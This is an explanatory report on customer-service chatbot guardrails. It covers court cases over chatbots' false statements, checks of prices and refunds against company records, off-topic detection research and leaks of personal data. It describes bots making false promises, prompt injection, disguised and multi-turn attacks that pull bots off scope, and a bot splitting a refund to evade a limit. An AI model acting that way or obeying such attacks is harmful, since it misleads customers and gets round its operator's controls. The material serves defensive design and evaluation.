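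The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance by the customer and a resulting loss. Air Canada said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, on a page linked in the chatbot's answer. Rivers rejected this argument because customers had no reason to trust one part of a website over another, or to check one against the other.

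The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. The damages are C$20 too low by the decision's own figures. The two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, not the C$1,630.36 used in the decision, and the total for one of the reduced fares is also off by C$10.

The decision has limited legal weight. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, lawyers at Webber Wentzel, note in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (2026) that it does not bind South African courts, which have no reported chatbot case. They expect those courts to accept similar reasoning, though. The decision also doesn't settle whether contract terms could protect a company, because Air Canada relied on terms that it never gave the tribunal. The airline didn't explain how its bot worked either, so the cause of the wrong answer is unknown.

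### Two cases from 2026

The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a German company offering cosmetic treatments, over its website's chatbot. A user had asked whether the company's two managing doctors were *Fachärzte* (doctors with recognised specialist training) in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes, and when asked again in other words, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists. Each reply ended with an offer to book an appointment.

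Aesthetify said the bot's knowledge base contained only material such as the company's web pages and FAQs. Both sides agreed that this material made no false claims about the doctors' qualifications. The company argued that the bot's answers were not the company's own conduct because the bot worked autonomously. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this argument and barred the company from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

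After the complaint, Aesthetify added a prompt instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained "Facharzt", and a filter to suppress the word in replies. The court treated the success of these changes as evidence that the company had control over the bot all along. It also relied on the company's decision to use the chatbot in the first place, so going without guardrails wouldn't necessarily make a company safer. The filter is crude because it would also suppress true statements about other doctors on Aesthetify's staff, advertised at some point, who did hold specialist titles.

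German unfair competition law required only that the false titles could lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made, so the ruling did not depend on showing that a patient had lost money. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the judgment was not final as of June, because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the Hamm and Air Canada cases as early signs that judges will apply the same liability standards to chatbots as to static web pages.

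The other case never reached a court. A customer facing a large repair bill asked BMW Toronto about selling back a 2021 BMW X3, and a chatbot called Quinn texted an offer of C$27,162.79 (The Drive). According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), this was the amount the customer still owed on the car. An employee withdrew the offer and explained that the bot had confused the loan balance with the purchase price.

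The dealership then offered C$20,000. UCDA, a car dealers' association, thought there was no enforceable contract because the customer had asked for more money instead of accepting the original offer. But the dealership reinstated that offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it. The mistake cost the dealership about C$7,000, though it may well have had no legal duty to pay.

### Matching promises to a system of record

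A rule to prevent these failures requires every price, date, eligibility condition and commitment in a reply to match the system of record, the source that the company treats as authoritative for that fact. The rule also requires the company's software to confirm that an action is permitted before carrying it out.

| Bot's statement | System of record | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| "The Margherita costs $12." | Menu table | Compare the value exactly |
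| "You can still return it." | Refund policy and order database | Test the statement against the policy's conditions |
| "I've refunded your $38." | Payment log | Check permission before the refund, and the log before the reply |

The test is only as accurate as the company record it relies on. If the website and the staff handbook give different refund periods, someone has to decide which is right before a program can check the chatbot's answer.

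### Comparing values exactly

A price check compares each amount in the reply with the item's entry in the menu table. It must first convert both to the same format, because "$12" and "12.00" are the same price but don't match as text.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version for data that a model has extracted from documents. In the paper's example, the program scores the total from an insurance claim out of 1. The total gets 0.30 for appearing in the document, 0.40 for appearing next to the right label, such as "Total Due", 0.15 for being a well-formed amount and 0.15 for falling in a plausible range. The correct total, €1,234.56, scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and writes €1,243.56, the total scores only 0.30, for format and range.

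Their program also accepts approximate matches, which suits names with varying spellings but not prices. The two totals above share seven of their eight characters in the same order, so approximate matching could give the wrong total a high score.

In July 2026 they tested a simplified version on 2,700 replies from RAGTruth, the set of human-labelled replies used in several of the studies above. The program combined exact matches, approximate matches and simple arithmetic, and used one threshold for all three kinds of reply. The number of bad replies and the false-positive rate below are calculated from their published precision and recall.

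| Kind of reply (900 each) | Bad replies | Bad replies caught | Good replies flagged | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a business from a data record | 579 | 95% | 91% | 0.667 |
| Summary | 204 | 48% | 38% | 0.575 |
| Answer to a question | 160 | 91% | 76% | 0.569 |

As in Bouke's comparison, guessing would give a ranking score of 0.5. On replies written from a data record, the method reached an F1 of 0.776. Flagging every reply would have scored 0.783, because nearly two-thirds of them were bad. Răduță and colleagues are therefore too generous in calling the method a strong detector for these replies.

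Language-model judges did much better on the full set. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a ranking score of 0.846 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.843, against 0.640 for value matching. Averaging a judge's score with the matching score slightly lowered the judges' ranking scores. The researchers work for FlowX.AI, which sells the kind of system they describe, but they reported this unflattering result plainly and did not test its product.

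A price check could still work despite the poor result. The experiment involved finding many kinds of values in free text, where a correct reply may contain "10 pm" when the record has "22:00". A shop's program can compare the price of a named pizza with one cell in a table, which is a much easier task that the experiment didn't test.

Even a perfect value match can miss several kinds of error:

- **A real value in the wrong role.** The BMW offer was a genuine figure from the customer's loan. In the scoring scheme above it could earn 0.60, losing only the points for the label.
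- **A missing condition.** "Large pizzas are 20% off" contains the correct percentage but leaves out Tuesday.
- **A false promise with no value in it.** The harmful part of the Air Canada reply was the permission to apply after travelling, which a comparison of numbers would not test.
- **An outdated record.** If nobody has updated the menu table, the program approves last year's price.

### Writing the policy as logical conditions

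Eligibility usually depends on several facts. Suppose Alfredo's also sells pizza stones by post and lets customers return an unused stone within 30 days of delivery. The bot may refund up to $50 per order, and a manager decides on anything larger.

Let *u* mean that the stone is unused, *d* the number of days since delivery, and *a* the total refund on the order in dollars, including earlier refunds. The policy becomes:

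may return = *u* and 0 ≤ *d* ≤ 30

bot may refund = may return and *a* ≤ 50

A formal-logic check tests a reply against conditions like these. Before launch, a person or a language model translates the written policy into logic. During a conversation, a language model translates the customer's situation into facts and the bot's draft into a claim. The claim is then tested by a solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together. Amazon offers this kind of check to its cloud customers as "Automated Reasoning checks".

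The solver checks whether the policy and the facts can all hold if the claim is true, and then whether they can all hold if it is false.

| Can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The claim follows from the policy and the facts |
| No | Yes | The claim contradicts them |
| Yes | Yes | The facts are not enough to decide |
| No | No | The policy and the facts conflict, so something is wrong with the set-up |

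Here is how it would handle four requests about a pizza stone:

| Customer's situation | Bot's draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $38, unused, delivered 12 days ago | "I can refund your $38." | Follows |
| $38, unused, delivered 41 days ago | "You can still return it." | Contradicts the 30-day window |
| $38, delivered 12 days ago, condition unknown | "You can return it." | Undecided, so the bot should ask if the stone is unused |
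| $64, unused, delivered 12 days ago | "I can refund your $64." | Contradicts the $50 limit, so a manager should decide |

Value matching would probably have passed the third draft because that draft contains no value to compare. The check would also have caught Air Canada's mistake if someone had encoded the rule against applying after travel.

Now suppose the developer counts the 30 days from the order instead of the delivery. A customer ordered a $38 stone 33 days ago and received it 26 days ago, so the written policy gives them four more days to return it. The encoded rule compares 33 with 30, so the check blocks the correct reply, "You can return it", and would approve the false reply, "You're too late for a refund". The solver applies the encoded rule correctly, but that rule doesn't match the policy.

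Errors like this are hard to notice because a refusal backed by a formal proof looks trustworthy. The best defence is a set of test cases written by someone who knows the policy and hasn't seen the encoded version. The set should include cases on either side of each limit, such as days 30 and 31. It should also include orders with slow delivery, because the mistake would never show up if every order arrived on the day it was placed.

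The translation during the conversation can also fail. If the language model records 14 days instead of 41, the solver will approve a refund that the policy forbids. The developer can avoid this error by taking dates and amounts from the order database. Policies that depend on words like "reasonable" are harder to encode, and a person or an LLM judge has to interpret them.

### Checking permission before an action

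A chatbot that can issue refunds needs a check on the refund itself, whatever its reply says. The model should only be able to request a refund, and a separate program should decide whether to make it:

```text
order = look up the order in the database
total = earlier refunds on this order + requested amount

if the order belongs to another customer:     refuse
if requested amount is zero or less:          refuse
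if delivery was more than 30 days ago:        refuse
if total is more than the customer paid:      refuse
if nobody has recorded the stone as unused:   ask or inspect
if total is more than $50:                    send to a manager
otherwise:                                    make the refund
```

The program gets the delivery date and the amount paid from the database, not from the model, so a customer gains nothing by persuading the bot that a stone arrived yesterday. The customer's identity must also come from the login, not a name in the chat.

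The limit applies to the whole order because a limit on each request would be easy to evade. A bot that can't refund $64 might make two refunds of $32, perhaps because the customer suggested it. The program also has to process refunds on an order one at a time, or two simultaneous requests could both pass the check before either is added to the total.

These limits hold even if the model misbehaves, as long as it has no other way to move money. Răduță and colleagues recommend similar controls, including a fixed set of workflow steps and hard caps on tool calls, but their experiment did not test them. Sikaroudi's airline booking program enforced confirmation in the same way, by withholding the tools until the customer said yes.

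A permission check can block a refund, but it can't stop the model from falsely writing, "I've refunded your $38." The reply therefore needs its own check against the payment log. A promise such as "You'll have your money by Friday" also needs a record to support it, such as a scheduled payment with that date.

### Reaching a human agent in California

When a promise fails one of these tests, the natural fallback is often to hand the customer to a person. From January 1, 2027, large companies in California will have to offer a human representative whenever a customer asks for one during business hours. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the statute, which covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue and customers whose account address is in California. Alfredo's is far too small to be covered.

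A covered business must provide a simple way to request a human agent on every platform where it offers customer service, including its chatbot. It must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes (five in earlier versions of the bill), or offer a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep the customer's total wait under an hour. The business may not present the chatbot as a human.

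Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A business meets the good-faith requirement if it follows reasonable commercial standards designed to achieve compliance, so missing the 15-minute target once is not automatically a violation. The law exempts hospitals' healthcare communications, consumer reporting agencies and some other services, and excuses delays caused by emergencies or outages.

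The duty applies when a customer asks for a person, whether or not a guardrail has failed. A company could meet the law's requirements and still let its bot invent a refund policy, as long as customers could ask for a person. The bot must also recognise ordinary requests such as "Let me talk to someone", and no other check should block them. The 15-minute limit does not apply when the "request or connection" is by email, web form or voicemail. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a bot could answer a request for a person by sending the customer to a form.

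According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already adapting by building the handover to a human into their customer-service products, and Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This removes one reason for a company to keep a struggling customer with the bot.

A quick handover helps only if the employee can see what went wrong. For a refund dispute, the system should pass on the conversation, the order, the rule that failed and anything the bot promised. Otherwise, the employee may apply the written policy without knowing that the customer spent money because the bot described a different one.

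## Off-topic replies and replies that miss the question

A chatbot's reply can be irrelevant because the bot answered a request outside its purpose or because the reply doesn't address a reasonable request, and these failures need different checks.

In one of the course demonstrations that cbarkinozer reproduced, a user asks the pizzeria's bot to compare two pickup trucks, the Ford F-150 and the Ford Ranger. The lesson *Keeping a chatbot on topic* shows the bot answering with a detailed list that covers points such as versatility and convenience. The user's message also includes instructions to help with anything, so this is partly a prompt injection. The comparison may well have been accurate, but a pizzeria has no reason to pay for it or offer it under its own name.

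Suppose a customer asks, "Do you deliver to Harbour Street?" and the bot lists the pizzas with their prices. The reply doesn't answer the question, but it would pass both a topic check and a groundedness check because the menu is a permitted topic and every price is right.

Off-topic replies have embarrassed large companies. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) describes a LinkedIn post in which the restaurant chain's support bot answers coding questions. Chipotle has since fixed the problem. McLaughlin and Holmes report in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that the software company Sierra apologised to Gap after someone got the retailer's chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany.

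CX Foundation considers the Chipotle episode a minor embarrassment, which seems right for coding help, but advice in a regulated field is more serious. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant meant to explain how a clinical research system is configured. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, answering could breach regulations even if the recommendation is correct.

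### Scope depends on the bot as well as the message

No message is off topic in itself. The truck question would be perfectly ordinary on a Ford dealer's website. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, therefore define the task as a decision about a pair:

*F*(*S*, *U*) = 1 if the user message *U* is outside the scope set by the system prompt *S*, and 0 otherwise.

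The definition works only if the system prompt sets a scope. Chua and colleagues point out that "off-topic" means little for a bot prompted to chat about anything.

### Topic lists

The simplest way to state a scope is to list topics. In the *Restrict to Topic Guardrail* documentation for Drupal, a website-building system, the developer can list valid topics, invalid topics or both. A language model names the topics in a message, and a program compares those names with the lists. To pass, the message must match at least one valid topic, if any are listed, and no invalid ones. The match can be exact or approximate, and an approximate match can count "deliveries" as "delivery".

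Rajpal's course uses BART, a model from Meta, to recognise topics. The model takes the message as a premise and a sentence such as "This text is about cars" as a hypothesis, and scores how strongly the premise entails the hypothesis. If the score is high enough, the check assigns that topic to the message. The developer can add a topic by typing its name, without collecting examples.

A list of forbidden topics would stop the truck question only if someone had thought to include cars, while a list of permitted topics would stop it even if no one had anticipated it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at Uber, with a language model as the judge. The test messages included users' requests and bots' replies for four assistants, which covered office work, workplace chat, banking and travel. Many of the out-of-scope messages were ordinary requests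 meant for one of the other assistants, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking assistant.

| What the judge received | Out-of-scope messages caught | Acceptable messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Permitted requests | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Permitted requests, reworded after a review of errors | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Forbidden requests | 14.5% | 8.7% |
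| Reworded permitted requests and forbidden requests | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The comparison is biased towards permitted lists, because Pal and colleagues labelled the messages using the same list they gave the judge. The forbidden list mostly described attacks, and a list that also named common unrelated subjects would probably catch more than 14.5%. It is still easy to believe that permitted lists work better, since a shop can describe what its bot is for in ten lines but could never list every unrelated subject.

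### Why similarity scores catch too little

A developer can also compare embeddings, the vectors that the search already uses. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that rejects a question if its average cosine similarity to the retrieved passages is below 0.3. The assistant also rejects a reply if its average similarity to the passages is below 0.5.

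Averaging the passages' scores can make the assistant reject a question it could answer. Suppose one passage answers the question and scores 0.75, while the other four score 0.15, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10. The average is 0.25, so the assistant rejects the question. Using the highest score instead would avoid this. The reply check compares the reply with the passages but not with the question, so if the search had returned the menu for the Harbour Street question, a reply listing the menu would score very well.

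Chua and colleagues directly measured the similarity between the system prompt and the user's message. At their chosen threshold, 97% of the messages this method flagged were off topic, but it caught only 42% of the off-topic messages. Pal and colleagues rejected embeddings for Uber because each assistant would need its own thresholds and a constantly updated store of examples, and because the method worked poorly on new kinds of request.

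### Training a classifier on invented requests

A trained classifier can do better, but a company that hasn't launched its bot has no real messages to train it on. Chua and colleagues, at Singapore's Government Technology Agency and the National University of Singapore, had GPT-4o invent some. They first described the problem in words, including awkward cases such as very short messages and messages in other languages. They then asked GPT-4o to write system prompts for many kinds of bot, with on-topic and off-topic messages for each. To keep the examples from sounding alike, they varied the subject, style, length, random words in the instructions, and settings that control how predictable the model's output is. This produced more than two million labelled pairs, of which they used only a small part.

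They trained two small models on the pairs. One, a cross-encoder, reads the system prompt and the message together as a single text. The other, a bi-encoder, turns each into vectors separately and then compares them. These are the results on 17,201 invented pairs that the models had not seen in training:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of prompt and message | 97% | 42% |
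| Similarity to six labelled examples | 94% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, told in its prompt to refuse off-topic requests | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini as a separate judge | 95% | 99% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 99% | 95% |
| Trained cross-encoder | 99% | 99% |

Both trained models took about 0.03 seconds per pair on an older graphics card. The agency has used them internally since September 2024, typically with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. They also did well on pairs written by Gemini, Claude and Llama models, but no person wrote any of these test messages.

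Real messages appear to be much harder to classify. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built a topic check for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about cash management. They trained a small model on 250 real on-topic queries and 250 invented off-topic ones, then tested it on 200 real queries that people had labelled, 46 of them off topic. It was right 76% of the time, slightly less than the 77% that a check would score by passing every query.

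Lakara and colleagues also report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for on-topic and off-topic queries. Their trained model scored 0.66. The same model without training scored 0.44, as would a check that passes every query. The two published figures for the trained model imply that it caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 on-topic ones.

GPT-5.2, given only a written prompt, scored 0.45, which implies that it caught about two of the 46. A model that capable should recognise far more, so the low score may be largely due to the prompt, which another language model had written. The test is small and covers one bot, but it is a good reason not to expect 99% from a classifier that has seen only invented messages.

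### Drift in the middle of a conversation

Conversations often drift off topic gradually. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bot that only books flights and has just confirmed one to Miami. If the user then asks for a good book, the change of subject is obvious. A question about the best beaches near Miami is also off topic, even though it follows naturally from the flight.

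The NVIDIA researchers built a training set of distractors, which are user messages that try to pull the bot off its task. A language model wrote 60 scenarios in each of nine fields, such as health and banking. For each scenario, it wrote a detailed system prompt and two conversations that followed the prompt. It then wrote distractors for five different places in each of the 1,080 conversations. The researchers paired every distractor with a standard refusal and trained their models on the result. For a harder test, they had two experts write distractors for 20 banking conversations.

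| Model | Refused machine-written distractors | Refused human-written distractors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.0% | 52.5% |
| Mixtral | 47.3% | 5.0% |
| NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter model | 22.9% | 10.1% |
| The NVIDIA model after training on GPT-4's conversations | 99.2% | 74.7% |
| The NVIDIA model after training on Mixtral's conversations | 99.8% | 94.9% |

Every model did worse on the human-written distractors, which tended to be closer in meaning to the bot's previous message. The most resistant version also refused about 3% of the acceptable messages in that test, compared with 0.5% for the version trained on GPT-4's conversations. The scoring relied on phrases such as "I am sorry" to detect refusals, so it could have missed refusals worded differently.

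Models were also more likely to follow a distractor later in a conversation. GPT-4 Turbo's rate rose only from 14% at the first position tested to 19% at the ninth, but the untrained NVIDIA model's rose from 22% to 86%. A test using only single opening questions would not detect this increase.

A separate check needs the conversation too. "What about the other one?" could refer to a pizza or a truck, and only the earlier messages show which. Uber's guardrail checks each message and reply on its own, and Pal and colleagues list whole-conversation checks as future work. Sreedhar and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the whole conversation and asked it to reason about whether the last message respected the scenario. It caught 57.6% of the human-written distractors this way, compared with 52.5% when it was acting as the bot. The gain is small, and the extra call delays every reply.

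### How well models keep to their scope on their own

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a system prompt is enough to keep a model within its scope. Each of its 21 bots, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, had a prompt listing what it should and shouldn't do. Each bot received 50 in-scope questions in English and 3,351 plain out-of-scope ones from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects such as physics and law. It also received disguised versions of the out-of-scope questions, which a language model had reworded to look like ordinary requests to that bot while still asking for the same information.

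The overall score combines *A*, the percentage of in-scope questions the bot accepts, with *R*, the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised questions. It is their harmonic mean:

score = 2*AR* / (*A* + *R*)

A bot that accepts everything has an *R* of 0 and scores 0. A bot that refuses everything also scores 0. An ordinary average would give both 50.

Qwen-3 235B, a large open model, accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions and refused 99.32% of plain out-of-scope questions but only 28.70% of disguised ones. Its *R* is (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01, and its score is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77.

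| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain refused | Disguised refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93 |

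Mistral 24B scores higher than Qwen-3 235B because it handles disguised questions better, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the legitimate questions. Few shops would accept that tradeoff. Without the disguised questions, Qwen would score 99.2 and Mistral 84.5.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The best of the tested models already refused nearly everything, so plain requests are probably not much of a problem for the leading models of late 2026. They may still be a problem for the small, cheaper models that many companies use for customer support. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only 7.9% of the plain questions. Exam questions also differ from what customers type, so a company should write its own test requests.

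Answering one off-topic question can make a chatbot more likely to answer the next. Lei and colleagues gave a human-resources bot a disguised question that it was known to accept, followed by another out-of-scope question. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% when the second question was plain, and from 68.9% to 2.8% when it was disguised. Gemma-3 27B still refused nearly all the plain questions but far fewer of the disguised ones. Removing an off-topic exchange from the history before the model writes its next reply might help, although the experiment didn't test this.

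Lei and colleagues also tried adding a sentence after the user's message. In one version, they told the model to disregard the text above and return to its system prompt. In the other, they told it to reduce the request to its simplest form and then respond, which tends to expose a disguised request.

| Model | Score with no addition | Pointed back to the system prompt | Request reduced first |
|---|---|---|---|
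| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.92 | 94.99 | 77.25 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65.10 | 91.86 | 83.20 |
| GPT-5 | 89.04 | 91.89 | 92.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.90 | 71.44 | 83.57 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 63.92 | 51.19 | 57.50 |

For Llama, one added sentence closed nearly all of the gap with the best models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, pointing back to the system prompt cut acceptance of in-scope questions from 96.67% to 56.57%, perhaps because the text the model was told to disregard included the customer's question. The additions take almost no effort to try, but a developer has to test them on both legitimate and off-topic requests.

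### Borderline requests and the cost of a narrow scope

Many requests fall near the edge of a bot's scope, and the operator has to decide what to do with them. These are some that Alfredo's might receive:

| Request | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| "I've forgotten my password." | Help. Website accounts are in scope, though a topic list containing only food would block this |
| "Which wine goes with the Diavola?" | Answer if the shop sells wine. Otherwise the owner has to choose |
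| "One Funghi, please. And should I buy a Ranger?" | Take the order and decline the rest |
| "I've eaten the Funghi and my throat is swelling." | Tell the customer to call emergency services, whatever the topic list contains |

Uber's check blocked 92.2% of messages that combined a legitimate request with an out-of-scope or hostile one. This strictness is sensible when the extra part asks a bank's assistant to send data to a stranger, but at a pizzeria it would block a valid order for a Funghi pizza because the same message included an off-topic request.

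Narrow scopes also block good requests, and because off-topic requests are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct blocks. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 messages to the shop are out of scope. At the rates for Uber's reworded list, the check would catch about 19 of them and block about 35 of the 980 good ones. Pal and colleagues report better figures in production, with fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions blocked, but even 1% would mean about ten blocked customers for 19 off-topic messages caught. Answering a request for a truck comparison costs the shop a fraction of a cent and may get it mocked on social media, whereas a blocked customer may order elsewhere. It therefore makes sense to block harmless chat only when it is clearly off-topic and to be much stricter about medical or legal advice.

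A narrow scope, however, stops many dangerous requests without anyone having to list them, since few of them relate to the chatbot's subject. When Chua and colleagues paired prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, with randomly chosen system prompts, their bi-encoder flagged 99% as off topic. Olson (2025) reports in *AI’s Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot* that some companies have gone further and dropped open-ended chat altogether because of worries about liability and control.

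A wrongly blocked customer loses less if the bot redirects the conversation instead of ending it. In an example from Sreedhar and colleagues, a user setting up an international transfer asks how banks choose security questions. The bot replies in one sentence, then returns to the password reset required for the transfer.

Uber finds gaps in its lists by running a new check in "shadow mode", where it records verdicts on real messages but blocks nothing. People review a sample of the verdicts before the check takes effect. A small shop could do the same for a week or two and read every message the check would have blocked.

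### Replies that miss the question

None of these scope checks would catch the menu sent in answer to the Harbour Street question. A check for that failure has to compare the reply with the question, but the faithfulness score compares the reply only with the passages.

RAGAS, an open-source library for testing retrieval chatbots, has a widely used score for this. A language model reads the reply and writes several questions that it would answer. An embedding model then measures how similar each of those is to the customer's actual question, and the score is the average:

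relevance = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

Here *s*₁ is the cosine similarity between the customer's question and the first generated question, and so on. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Reply to "Do you deliver to Harbour Street?" | Generated questions | Similarities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We have the Margherita at $12 and the Funghi at $14." | "What pizzas do you have?" "How much is a Margherita?" "What does the Funghi cost?" | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.40 |
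| "Yes, we deliver to Harbour Street for $3." | "Do you deliver to Harbour Street?" "What does delivery to Harbour Street cost?" "Where do you deliver?" | 1.00, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.90 |

The score separates these two replies well, but it doesn't measure whether an answer is true. If the shop doesn't deliver to Harbour Street, the second reply is wrong and still scores 0.90. "No, we don't deliver to Harbour Street" would get a similar score because it would lead to much the same questions.

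RAGAS has the model mark evasive replies and gives them a relevance score of zero, even when declining to answer is correct. If the documents don't mention Harbour Street, for example, the right reply is "I don't know, but I can connect you with someone who does." A developer who tuned the bot to raise its average relevance score would therefore be rewarding guesses, much as ordinary benchmarks do.

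The score can also underrate short and long answers. A bare "Yes" may answer the question completely, but no model could work out the question from it. A reply that adds a useful warning about late-night delivery may lose points because some of the generated questions will be about the warning. The score is more useful for comparing two versions of a bot over many conversations, with refusals counted separately, than for blocking individual replies.

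For a live check, an LLM judge with a written rule is probably better. The rule might be: "The reply must answer every part of the customer's question, or state plainly which part it can't answer." This allows an honest refusal and a bare "Yes", but catches a reply that gives the delivery fee and ignores a question about the delivery time. The judge can't check whether the fee is right, so the shop still needs its price check.

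The fix for a reply that fails this test depends on why it failed. If the retrieved passages include the delivery area, the model probably misread the question and can try again with the question repeated after the passages. If they contain only the menu, the system should search again for "delivery Harbour Street" before the model tries again.

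## Leaks of personal and confidential data

A reply can be on topic, accurate and supported by the documents, and still go to someone who has no right to read it. Data can also leak without appearing in any reply. In a demonstration from Rajpal's course, a customer asks a pizzeria's bot for the last three months of orders and adds, in the version that cbarkinozer reproduced, "my name is hank tate and my phone number is 555-123-4567". The bot replies that it can't help. In the lesson *Failure modes in RAG applications*, Rajpal then opens the bot's stored messages, which contain Hank's name and number, along with personal details of the pizzeria's staff from a document the search had retrieved. The system had also sent Hank's message to OpenAI, which runs the model.

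| Route | Example | Rule | Where it must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the customer to the model provider and the logs | Hank types a name and phone number | Mask personal data the model doesn't need | Before the model call and before logging |
| From the document store to the model | A customer's question retrieves the staff phone list | Search only what this user may read | In the search |
| From the model to the reader | The bot repeats a chef's private number or its own system prompt | Protected text must not reach anyone without a right to it | On the draft reply, and when writing the prompt |
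| From one session to another | The next customer receives Hank's order status | Return stored data only to the account it belongs to | In storage and caches |

### What happens to data that a customer types

A shop that rents its chatbot's model sends every message to an outside company, sometimes through a reseller. Copies also stay in the shop's logs and in the records developers keep for debugging.

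A test that the security firm Dragos published in November 2026 suggests that some of these outside companies handle the data badly. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researcher HD Moore sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services over five months, each containing a different fake secret, such as a password or a unique web address. Moore sent each secret to only one provider and controlled the only systems where it could be used, so any use revealed which provider had leaked it.

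Intruders had breached three providers without the companies noticing, and some resellers were logging prompts. iMagazine's *Badacz wysłał 2 miliony pułapek w promptach AI* (2026) adds that data leaked from the US to China even though the requests carried a flag telling providers to retain nothing. The method detects only secrets that someone tries to use, so it could easily miss the theft of names and phone numbers, the kind of leak that matters most to a shop's customers.

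Personal data can also leak in a simpler way, through carelessly stored logs. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found that the AI platform 302.ai had exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). There was no confirmed misuse of the files.

The safest course is to remove personal data before the message leaves the shop. In the lesson *Ensuring no personal identifiable information (PII) is leaked*, a check blocks Hank's whole message when it finds a name or phone number. The message doesn't reach OpenAI or the stored history, but Hank gets an error instead of an answer. Masking only the name and number would keep the request usable. The lesson also uses Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data, which by default also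 masks "the last 3 months". The bot needs that date range, so the developer should choose which kinds of data to mask.

If the bot can look up orders, a program inside the shop's own systems can swap the real values back in before searching. As with refunds, the program should still take the customer's identity from the login.

### How a program finds and masks personal data

*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the full procedure using resumes that a company sends to a language model. It starts with patterns, which describe the shape of a piece of text. The phone pattern matches a ten-digit US number with or without brackets, dots, dashes or spaces. The date-of-birth pattern matches a date only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", so that it doesn't match employment years. It would miss the birth date of a customer who writes "I turned 40 on the 17th of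 April".

Pattern matching takes little enough computation to run on both messages and replies. Drupal's *[Meta] AI PII Guardrails Recipe* uses it to check both for email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and bank account numbers, without calling a language model.

Some numbers, such as payment card numbers but not phone numbers, also contain a checksum, which helps distinguish them from other strings of digits. To check a card number, the program starts at the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30, so it passes. A random 16-digit order number has a one in ten chance of passing too, so some false matches remain.

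Names have no fixed format, so the system needs other methods to find them. If it already has the name of the person whose data it is handling, it can search for the full name and each part of it, ignoring capitalization. This quick check would find "hank tate" in a message from Hank's account. But if a pizzeria customer named Basil ordered a pizza "without basil", it would also remove the last word of the request.

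The system can detect the names of people it has no record of by using named-entity recognition, in which a trained model marks words that refer to people, places or organisations. Yashwant and colleagues used the open-source library spaCy, which marked "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, so they added a short list of words to ignore. Other businesses would probably need different words on their lists.

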